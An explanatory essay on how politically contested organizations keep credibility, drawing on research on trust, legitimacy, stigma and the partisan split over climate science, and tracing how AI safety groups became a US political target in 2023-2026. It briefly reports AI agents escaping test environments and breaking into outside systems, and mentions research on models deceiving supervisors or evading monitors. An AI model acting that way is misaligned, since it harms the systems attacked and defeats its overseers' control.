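# How Politically Contested Organizations Keep Credibility, and What AI Safety Groups Can Learn

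## What credibility is, and what makes an organization politically contested

A politically contested organization is one that a large part of the public suspects of serving a political side. Climate panels and public health agencies have faced that suspicion for years. Non-profits that work on the dangers of advanced AI began to face it in 2026, when they became a target of national politics in the United States. The findings of all these organizations do little good unless people who distrust the source accept them. For example, a test showing that an AI model can slip past its overseers changes nothing in a legislature if only the members who already wanted to regulate AI believe it.

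A politically contested organization needs credibility, meaning how far an audience takes its statements as evidence of the truth. Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley, who ran experiments on persuasion at Yale, reported in 1953 that credibility depends on expertise and on trustworthiness, by which they meant the lack of a motive to lie. People who doubt a contested organization usually doubt its motives. Opponents of a climate panel, for example, may grant that its members know their physics but still say that they have careers to protect.

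Credibility is easy to confuse with trust, legitimacy and reputation, and a lack of credibility is easy to confuse with stigma. Organization researchers define all four terms separately, and the differences matter because fixing a problem with one may not fix problems with the others.

### Trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that it will do something the truster considers important, whether or not the truster can monitor it. The paper argues that trust comes from perceiving three qualities in the other party: ability, which is competence in a particular domain; benevolence, which is goodwill towards the truster apart from any profit motive; and integrity, which is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable.

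Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. Even if the mentor knows the company thoroughly and has always been honest, the employee may not confess a mistake to someone who feels no attachment to them, because an honest manager could use the confession to help the company and hurt the employee. A kind but incompetent mentor is also a risk, since they can wreck the employee's career by telling the wrong person.

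By this definition of integrity, a group can keep strictly to its principles and still look unprincipled to people who reject them. Mayer and colleagues also expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before the truster has seen much evidence of goodwill, and benevolence to matter more as the two sides deal with each other. If that is also true of organizations, one that meets its opponents only in hearings and press releases never gets to the stage where goodwill could help it. But the model describes two individuals at work, and Mayer and colleagues presented it as propositions for others to test.

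They also distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts that boss with bad news. A think tank that always reaches its party's conclusion is also predictable, and outsiders learn nothing from its reports. People can cooperate without trust when outside controls leave them little to lose. Credibility therefore does not always require trust, because an opponent who can rerun a calculation has little reason to care about the character of whoever ran it first.

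### Legitimacy and reputation

Legitimacy is the general judgement that an organization's existence and conduct are proper in its society. The standard definition comes from *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on the organization being so familiar that nobody thinks to question it. A national weather service has all three. Farmers need the forecasts, most people think it right for a government to provide them, and hardly anyone questions whether the service should exist.

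Suchman's original definition of legitimacy covered conduct that was "desirable, proper, or appropriate". *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter Suchman co-wrote, reduced this to perceived appropriateness because "desirable" invited confusion with reputation and status. It also described four states in which an organization can be. An organization is *accepted* when people take it for granted, *proper* when someone has examined and approved it, *debated* when people actively disagree about it, and *illegitimate* when its society thinks it should reform radically or close. A food company can be accepted by its customers but merely proper to the inspectors who visit every year. The inspectors' approval is less secure because they keep checking.

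Contested organizations are in the debated state. Deephouse and colleagues draw on an older distinction between performance challenges, which allege that an organization does its job badly, and value challenges, which allege that the job itself is wrong or serves the wrong people. They argue that evidence of competence answers performance challenges and evidence of good character answers value challenges. An organization that responds to a value challenge with more performance data therefore does not address its critics' objection.

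They expect the debated state to be short-lived because people prefer to sort organizations into acceptable and unacceptable. Siraz, Claes and colleagues (2022), in *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy*, object that people disagree to some extent about every organization, including legitimate ones, so debate cannot define a separate state. They instead propose three intermediate states: conditional legitimacy, where approval depends on conditions; unknown legitimacy; and conditional illegitimacy, where people disapprove of an organization but tolerate it because of mitigating factors. These categories are more useful to a contested organization than a single debated state. A senator who will hear an AI testing group's results only if the group stays out of lobbying has granted it conditional legitimacy, and the group knows it would lose that hearing by lobbying.

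Reputation concerns quality. *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma* (Devers, Dewett and colleagues, 2009) describes it as a signal that people use to predict how a particular organization will perform when they lack better information. Reputation sets an organization apart from its peers, whereas an organization either has legitimacy or lacks it. Deephouse and colleagues note that many people who happily buy a state lottery ticket would never place a bet with a bookmaker, even at much better odds. The bookmaker may have an excellent reputation for paying out, but it lacks legitimacy with these customers.

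### Stigma, and the difference between an event and a core

A stigma is a label that leads an audience to see an organization as fundamentally flawed and to avoid those linked to it. Devers and colleagues add that the label "deindividuates" the organization, so that people see it only as an example of a bad category. In their account, the process begins when a member of a group sees the organization violate the group's values. If the act seems severe and preventable, the observer takes it as proof that the organization's values are wholly opposed to the group's, rather than as a lapse. The observer then labels the organization and tries to persuade others to use the label. Often the label does not catch on. When it does, members of the group define themselves against the organization, deal with it less, and feel something like disgust or fear. An organization can have a poor reputation or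 lack legitimacy without provoking such feelings.

People sometimes blame an organization for a problem they don't think it caused. Devers and colleagues describe a case from earlier research in which travellers held the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey responsible for solving the homelessness in its stations, though they did not think it had caused the problem. After about a decade, many had come to see the authority's values as opposed to their own.

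In *Against all odds* (2008), Hudson distinguished event stigma from core stigma. Event stigma follows from something an organization did or suffered, such as an industrial accident or a bankruptcy. Core stigma attaches to its central attributes, "who it is, what it does, and whom it serves". Hudson called only event stigma recoverable. A bank that launders money can dismiss the staff responsible and close the unit, but a tobacco company cannot do the same because its stigma comes from its main business. In *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole* (2009), Hudson and Gerardo Okhuysen found that men's bathhouses survived by keeping disapproval from spreading to their customers, suppliers and regulators.

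"Nonrecoverable" is probably too strong, since later researchers have documented organizations that moved from stigma to acceptance. The evidence is also thin. *Stigma beyond levels* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covers 239 articles on stigma from leading journals in management, sociology and psychology, and only 25 of them dealt with organizations. Most of those examined how organizations cope with a stigma they already have. Few followed a stigma as it formed, so the step-by-step account above is a plausible theory illustrated by cases.

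The two kinds are still worth separating, because critics and defenders of a contested organization often argue without recognizing that they disagree about which one is at issue. Defenders treat a scandal as an event and expect an apology and a new policy to settle it, while critics treat it as evidence of the organization's core character.

### Can an organization be legitimate and stigmatized at once?

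Researchers disagree about whether stigma is the far end of illegitimacy. Hampel and Tracey's *Introducing a Spectrum of Moral Evaluation* (2019) places both on a single scale that runs from elevation through moral legitimacy, indifference and moral illegitimacy to stigma. In their example, environmentalists may revere Greenpeace, approve of an electric car maker, have no view of a virtual reality studio, disapprove of biofuel producers and stigmatize mining companies. A single scale is appealing because it allows an organization's position to change. Hampel and Tracey point to coal companies, which many investors once thought respectable and have since moved towards the bottom.

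Wesley Helms, Karen Patterson and Bryant Hudson replied in the same set of essays with *Let's Not "Taint" Stigma Research With Legitimacy, Please* (2019). They argue that stigma and legitimacy are distinct, and that an organization can be stigmatized and legitimate at once.

Much of the disagreement is about whose judgement is meant. Hampel and Tracey treat legitimacy as specific to an audience, so in their view an organization is both stigmatized and legitimate when two audiences place it at different points on the line. The harder case is a single person who holds both views, such as a voter who would defend a tobacco company's right to trade but would be ashamed to work for one. This voter does not refute the single line, because the line covers only moral judgement and the voter's tolerance rests on law and habit. Neither side has measured both judgements in the same people, so the question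 remains open.

A contested organization is safer, though, planning as if Helms, Patterson and Hudson are right. Charity registration, a university address or a government contract can establish that a group is legitimate, but people may still shun it.

### One act, two audiences

*Organizational Stigma* (Hudson, Patterson and Dong, 2025) describes stigma as "in the eye of the beholder", and the same is true of credibility. Keystone, a social enterprise in the east of England, began a programme to support migrants in its town. Some residents stigmatized it for this, while people in the charity world admired it. No version of the programme would have pleased both groups, because they disagreed about whether Keystone should support migrants at all.

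Organizations that defend themselves face the same difficulty. Deephouse and colleagues report a study by Anna Lamin and Srilata Zaheer of companies accused of using sweatshop labour. Investors and the general public reacted differently to the companies' replies, and highly defensive replies slowed the recovery of legitimacy with the public, as measured by press coverage. Neither case measured credibility, meaning belief in an organization's factual statements, but both show why a plan to restore credibility is incomplete unless it specifies the audience.

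Audiences can also apply different tests. Siraz and colleagues observe that some Americans judge gun ownership by the Second Amendment, some take the right for granted, some weigh it against the need for control, and some ask what would best protect them from an armed attacker. A research centre's careful estimate of gun deaths is relevant mainly to the last two groups. Labels also affect people's judgments before they read anything. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people ask whether an organization belongs to the category they expect for the task, as when Europeans expect a public body to run a prison. Someone who expects a neutral laboratory and finds an "advocacy group" may read no further.

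An organization becomes politically contested, then, when people challenge it mainly over values and supporters of rival parties disagree about it. Its competence may never be disputed. The debate can also last far longer than Deephouse and colleagues would expect, because each side has already made up its mind but there is still no agreement across society.

### The kinds of AI safety group

An AI safety group is a non-profit, institute or campaign that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. These groups need quite different things from their audiences.

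Evaluators test AI models or check a developer's safety practices, and report what they find. METR, in Berkeley, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can finish on their own, and Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that models deceive the people supervising them. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do similar work. Evaluators have the most to lose from partisan suspicion, because a test result is of little use if half a legislature dismisses it.

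Technical research groups look for ways to make AI systems safer. Redwood Research, for example, studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Other specialists can check much of this work, so these groups depend less on public opinion. Policy institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, write proposals for officials and need officials of both parties to keep reading them.

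Campaign groups openly seek a particular outcome. PauseAI, for example, organizes protests calling for a halt to development of the most powerful AI systems. Such a group can do well when the public knows exactly where it stands, and it would be strange to ask it to be neutral. Funders pay for much of the rest of the field. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

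Several AI safety groups have done both research and advocacy. The Center for AI Safety publishes technical research, and its sister organization co-sponsored a California bill on AI safety in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent two decades on theory before turning mainly to public warnings. People who first hear of such a group through its campaigning may judge its research as the work of a campaigner.

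Many of these groups also share a background in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to choose how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford and charity analysts in the United States, and its early followers gave to causes such as malaria nets. Part of the movement then concluded that preventing human extinction would do more good, and that AI was among the most likely causes of extinction. Effective altruists supplied much of the early staff and money for AI safety. Critics see a single network whose members fund, employ and cite one another. Defenders answer that hardly anyone else would fund the work at the time, and that many scientists who worry about AI have no connection with the movement.

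In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's best-known donor and had promised large sums to AI safety. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The groups that had taken his money could respond to this single event by condemning the fraud and returning the grants. But the complaint about the network is about who these groups are and whom they serve, so it would remain even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

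## How a subject or an organization comes to be identified with one party

Partisan coding is the process by which people come to see a subject or an organization as belonging to one political party. It tends to follow the same steps. First, a subject gains salience, meaning the public starts paying attention to it. Politicians and commentators, whom political scientists call party elites, then take opposing sides. The media report the sides, and each party's supporters follow the signals (elite cues) from their own leaders. Finally, people associate experts on the subject with the party that quotes them most. Half the country can start to see an organization as partisan this way, even if the organization hasn't changed anything it does.

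The best documented case is climate change in the United States, because pollsters were asking about it before the parties split.

### Climate opinion before and after the split

Republicans and Democrats barely differed in their beliefs about climate change until 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol to limit greenhouse gas emissions. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activity for warming, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026). In March 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%.

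Pew Research Center found a similar gap in the same month. Three-quarters of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told Pew that humans are the main cause of climate change, according to the National Center for Science Education's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). Asked whether the federal government should do more, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said yes. That gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

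| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are the main cause of warming, 2001 (Gallup) | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Humans are the main cause of warming, 2026 (Gallup) | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Humans are the main cause of warming, 2026 (Pew, in NCSE) | 75% | 21% | 54 |
| Warming will threaten my way of life, 2026 (Gallup) | 68% | 12% | 56 |
| The US should do more about climate, 2026 (Pew, in Insurance Journal) | 87% | 31% | 56 |

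Worry about climate change has shifted in both parties, but most of the recent change is among Democrats. The share of Democrats who worry "a great deal" averaged 49% between 2009 and 2016 and has averaged 69% since, while the Republican average fell from 15% to 11%, with a new low of 6% in 2026. Republican doubt therefore explains only part of the shift. Republicans are also divided by age. Nearly half of right-leaning Americans under 30 think the country is doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of Republicans over 50.

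### From the politicians to the voter

*Time to Wake Up* (2021), a computer analysis of speeches on the floor of Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that the climate agenda there shifted with news stories and outside events. Politicians, in turn, became more prominent in the news. They featured in about a quarter of climate coverage around the time of Kyoto and in more than half of it by 2014, according to *Unbalanced* (2021), an essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank.

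Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, was the most visible advocate for climate science. After his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, he appeared in nearly a quarter of network television stories on climate change, and in 2007 he appeared in more than half of those on Fox News. Three-quarters of Republicans already disliked him, and many had recently voted against him.

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) tested how much it matters to people which party backs a policy. Cohen gave 79 students, all with strong views on welfare, what looked like a newspaper report about a proposed state programme. In one version the programme paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. In the other it paid $250 and cut families off for life after eighteen months. Cohen also varied the programme's backers. Half the students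 read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, and the other half read the reverse.

Liberal students rated the programme 5.46 on average on a seven-point scale when they thought Democrats supported it, and 3.15 when they thought Democrats opposed it. Conservatives followed Republicans in the same way (5.49 and 2.69). Whether the programme was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings. Afterwards, the students said the details of the proposal had influenced them much more than the views of the typical Democrat or Republican.

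Cohen's explanation is that people use their party's position to work out what a policy is. A Republican who hears that other Republicans back a job training scheme will think of it as teaching skills, while one who hears nothing may think of it as giving money away. Few people have time to study welfare law, so it can be reasonable to rely on the judgement of people who share their values. Cohen expected the effect to be weak on subjects whose moral meaning is already fixed, such as abortion.

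Later experiments suggest that party cues have weaker effects than Cohen found with students who were committed partisans and read an invented story with an unusually blunt cue. *The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte, 2025) tested 70 real articles about political proposals, with and without their party cues, on 12,177 Americans and found mostly modest effects. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) found that giving people information about a policy weakens the cue's effect, but making them think harder does not.

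Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether a leader's position also makes supporters less receptive to opposing arguments. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), they paired 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues with the opposing view of Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Knowing the leader's position moved supporters toward it, but they gave the arguments against it no less weight (MIT Sloan, 2023). The experiments measured only the effects of brief exposure, though. Climate coverage carried the same kind of cues for twenty years, and nobody knows how small effects add up over that long.

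### Did Democrats push Republicans away?

Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalysed other researchers' experiments and found that a party's support for a policy raises approval among its own voters and lowers it among its opponents. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans came to doubt climate science mainly in reaction to cues from Democrats. They compared measures of scepticism from nearly 200 polls between 1986 and 2014 with news coverage, and found that Republican scepticism tended to follow messages from Democratic politicians. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science expressed more doubt about it.

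*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, gives a rival account. It blames think tanks, industry groups and a few contrarian scientists who spent decades manufacturing uncertainty, with help from journalists who quoted both sides. Merkley and Stecula looked for these messages in the news. People and groups who denied climate science appeared in no more than 25% of climate articles between 1984 and 2014, and only 16% of industry groups' messages expressed denial. Even Republican politicians were ambiguous. Under George W. Bush, less than a fifth of their messages cast doubt on the science. Between 90 and 100% of Democratic messages supported climate science or climate action, and at times Democrats appeared in more than half of all stories.

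These numbers weaken the idea that ordinary Republicans absorbed denial straight from the news, but they don't settle the matter. If the share did reach a quarter of articles, that is not small. The Breakthrough Institute's page on the exchange, *Debate*, which links to a reply by the climate communicator George Marshall, also includes the point that a confident performer with a good story beats a nervous scientist full of caveats, so counting appearances may understate the sceptics' reach. Merkley and Stecula acknowledge that the campaign may have influenced Republican politicians, who opposed climate science or policy in over 40% of their messages during Barack Obama's second term.

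### Why Republicans and not Democrats?

Cues explain how a position spreads through a party, but not why its leaders took that position, such as why Republican leaders became the doubters.

One explanation is money and organization. *Climate Change Denial & Skepticism*, a literature review, traces organized denial to conservative organizations and the energy industry in the middle of the twentieth century. A politician who hears from donors and friendly think tanks that the science is shaky has a motive and an excuse to oppose emission cuts. This version of the Oreskes and Conway account is consistent with the news counts, because it requires only that the campaign persuaded a few hundred officeholders.

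Another explanation is that people doubt a problem when the proposed remedy offends their party's values. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this *solution aversion* in 2014. They gave people a scientific statement about rising temperatures together with a policy response. When the response was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted the projected warming, and when it relied on the free market, 55% did. Democrats' answers hardly changed. But liberals who favoured gun control played down how common violent burglary was when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

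This fits the timing of the climate split, since the parties diverged around Kyoto, when a distant scientific problem led to a treaty with costs. It also complicates the result of Merkley and Stecula's polls. Democratic senators who discuss climate change in the news are usually proposing a law, so Republicans may have been reacting to the law as much as to the senator, and the polls cannot separate the two. Merkley and Stecula's experiment is better evidence that the messenger matters, although it measures only the effect of a single reading.

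Of the three explanations, the cue explanation has the strongest evidence for how voters divide. The clash with a party's values looks the most convincing explanation for which side the party takes in the first place, and the funded campaign seems to make the leaders' choice easier and harder to reverse.

### When experts inherit the label

*Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, 2018) surveyed climate scientists, students and university alumni about why experts disagree about climate change. On a scale from 0 to 4, students and alumni rated the importance of financial incentives at 3.2, compared with 2.1 among climate scientists. Students rated political ideology at 3.1 and alumni at 3.3, compared with 2.5 among climate scientists. Astrophysicists who study cosmic rays, which is not a partisan subject, rated the importance of ideology to disagreements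 in their own field at 0.9. The climate scientists' rating of 2.5 means that they too think politics plays a part in disagreements among their colleagues.

A partisan label can spread from one field to scientists in general. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026), 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans were at least fairly confident that scientists serve the public interest. Most of the gap dates from the pandemic, since the Republican share fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has stayed roughly level since. A 25-point gap is serious, but it is less than half the gap on climate, and most Republicans still have confidence in scientists. Confidence in other institutions has also fallen, with declines between 2020 and 2023 for all eight groups that Pew asked about, including the military.

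Outside the United States the pattern often disappears. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions and reported in 2025 that right-leaning people trusted scientists less in a number of Western countries, but that political orientation and trust were unrelated in most places. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed the data and found that the questions do not measure trust in quite the same way everywhere. Under their scoring, 62 of the 68 places changed rank, though usually by only about three positions, and the link that the original study had found between populist attitudes and distrust of scientists disappeared. The broad finding probably holds, but claims about any one country need care.

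Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found something similar for climate change. The United States was the only country studied where interest in politics predicted both conservatives' doubt and liberals' belief. If conservatism by itself led people to reject climate science, politically engaged conservatives in other countries should have shown the same pattern.

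### Is coding inevitable once a subject is salient?

Some people who work on AI safety think American politics turns anything with enough public attention into a fight between the parties, almost regardless of what advocates say or whom they work with. They conclude that advocates should keep AI out of the headlines for as long as possible and pass bills quietly. Merkley and Stecula support part of this view, since they describe a trade-off between drawing public attention to an issue and keeping it from becoming politicized.

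The claim that salient subjects become partisan is hard to test, because its supporters can always reply that an exception was not salient enough. The early months of Covid-19 are a useful test because public attention was about as high as it can get. Many Republican politicians first called the virus a hoax or just another flu. They reversed course as the situation worsened, and Republican opinion shifted with them. The public divided again later, as the parties' messages diverged. Salience alone cannot explain that sequence, although the pandemic did eventually become a partisan subject.

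Ozone depletion is a clearer exception. It was front-page news in the 1980s, and like climate change, it involved invisible gases that threatened future harm and a remedy that required an international treaty. Ronald Reagan's administration backed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. But only a handful of companies made the chemicals, and they could switch to substitutes, so the remedy cost little and offended few people's values. American parties were also much less hostile to each other then.

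A dispute can be famous without depending on party leaders, as with the one over evolution. Tesler found that conservatives who follow the news closely are more sceptical about climate change than other conservatives, but no more sceptical about evolution. In his experiment, greater agreement among Republicans in Congress would have reduced doubt about climate change but not about evolution.

Other subjects fall in between. A Pew researcher told Scientific American in 2026 that support for science funding is widespread in both parties. In Gallup's March poll, 38% of Republicans worried a great deal about polluted drinking water, more than six times the share who worried that much about climate change (UPI, 2026). In 2021, Merkley and Stecula listed vaccines as a subject with broad bipartisan support and warned that new mandates might end it. Trust in vaccines has since divided by party, so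 a subject can become identified with one party even after both have broadly supported it.

Advocates' actions seem to matter too. The National Rifle Association was mainly a club for hunters and marksmen until members opposed to gun control took over its 1977 convention. In 1980 it endorsed a presidential candidate, Ronald Reagan, for the first time. The association helped determine how the parties divided over gun policy, though they might have divided over it anyway.

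These examples are hand-picked, and a fair test would need a list of every subject that gained public attention, including the forgotten ones. The examples support only the weaker claim that, in the United States today, a prominent subject that needs legislation will probably become somewhat partisan, and that how partisan it becomes depends on who speaks for it and what remedy they propose.

AI is new to most voters and hard for them to judge directly, as climate change was in the 1990s. Neither party has a settled position on it, so early partisan cues could matter a lot. Staying quiet can at best delay AI safety groups' involvement in party politics, because politicians have to pass the laws needed to govern AI. The groups have more control over who speaks for them. A campaign with one famous partisan as its face repeats the problem climate advocates had with Al Gore, even if everything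 that person says is correct.

Organizations can also choose whether to attach policy proposals to their findings. If an evaluator reports how often a model evaded its monitors and calls for federal licensing in the same document, opponents of licensing have a reason to doubt the measurement. An evaluator loses little by separating the two, but a campaign group can't separate them because it exists to propose remedies. This advice comes from experiments on climate and crime, and nobody has shown that it works for AI.

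Critics of AI safety groups would add that a partisan label is sometimes accurate. A conservative who dislikes federal licensing and learns that a group wants Washington to license AI models has understood the group correctly and has a good reason to oppose its bill. But the group's support for licensing has no bearing on whether its test results are right.

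## How AI safety groups became a political target, 2023 to 2026

AI safety went through the steps of partisan coding out of order. Politicians began to take sides in 2023, when few voters were paying attention. Voters started paying attention in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Within a week, the president was telling his supporters that the danger was a hoax.

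### Early signals

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. His administration set up the US AI Safety Institute soon afterwards, and Britain founded its own around the same time. The order also covered discrimination and civil rights, which gave Republicans further grounds to object. In their 2024 platform they promised to repeal it and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, but he took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

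The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or free speech. Days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both kept testing models, but officials in both countries seem to have decided that the word "safety" was a liability.

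Republicans in Congress were not yet treating AI regulation as a Democratic cause. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and such lopsided votes are rare on subjects with a settled party line. The vote is weak evidence that senators feared rogue AI, since many Republican opponents of the moratorium mainly wanted states to stay free to protect children and musicians.

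Prominent people began attacking the safety groups themselves that October. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). The groups called these remarks an attempt to intimidate critics.

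Some AI safety groups were already trying to keep AI safety from becoming a left-wing cause. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, leaders of the Center for AI Safety met Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, in 2025, and their talks led to a campaign called Humans First. Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, was one of the campaign's public faces. She later said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* that the idea was never going to work because left and right operate so differently. Critics treated the outreach as infiltration. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* describes Humans First as a "censorship vehicle" that the effective altruist left had disguised for conservatives.

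By the spring of 2026 both sides were also recruiting social media personalities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British campaign group, worked with YouTube creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The agencies' client was a non-profit linked to the AI industry's main campaign fund.

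### From the break-in to the hoax

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that a swarm of experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. Members of both parties responded with bills two days later. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, another Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, Wang (2026) presents this chronology as evidence of a campaign.

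Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

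More famous scientists had given similar warnings with much less effect. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers, but he had no public backlash to build on (Fortune, 2026). By 2026 voters were angry about data centres. Senators Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Ted Cruz, on the right, both responded to Coxon. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's salience rose more in a week than in the previous year.

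Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow their development of more capable models. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators such as METR employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down.

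Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six posts on Truth Social. He called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax, "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or what he called the global warming scam, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, described this as rewriting a long debate in the "partisan grammar" of Trump's movement.

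Political leaders rarely give voters such explicit cues. Most voters know little about AI, but Republicans already had a view of climate science and of the Russia investigation, and Trump invited them to apply it to AI. His stated objections were mostly to the remedy. He said that a slowdown would hand the lead to China and that regulation would bankrupt AI companies. This resembles the solution aversion that Campbell and Kay found among Republicans on climate change.

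Officials then began to label AI safety advocates as effective altruists or doomers. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist, as Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The effective altruist label was still useful to critics. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini (2026) cites in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, and some have argued for open borders. This fits Devers and colleagues' account of stigma, because the label let critics treat a testing laboratory,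 a journalism charity and a company's chief executive as examples of one bad category.

METR's critics soon treated the group as part of Amodei's plan, although it had not written his essay. An evaluator that keeps policy out of its own reports can still become identified with a policy when someone else recommends the evaluator for the job.

### The critics' case

Many of the people who warn about AI, test it and report on it depend on a small circle of funders, and some of that money is tied to an AI company. Bass (2026), a commentator writing on X, reports that Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic stock into his foundation, Good Ventures. By Bass's figures, the stock was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Bass says that METR and the Tarbell Center, a charity that supports journalists who cover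 AI, depend on funders in this circle. He argues that if Anthropic thrives, there is more money for warnings about AI and for the evaluators who might police it, and if it fails, many of those jobs disappear. This can affect which ideas get funded even if nobody conspires. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar charge.

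The same people also move between the organizations. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped with the July letter. Wang found that Page Hedley, a Guidelight leader, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that Coxon had belonged to this circle before joining either company, had long believed in AI catastrophe, and timed his resignation with help from friends who knew how to attract publicity.

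Safety rules would also benefit established companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI can afford testing and audits and a small competitor may not. Developers who release their models openly would struggle to meet rules written for companies that keep theirs private. Amodei's second step would have rivals agree to limit how fast they improve their products, which would look like a cartel in most industries. He acknowledged that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.

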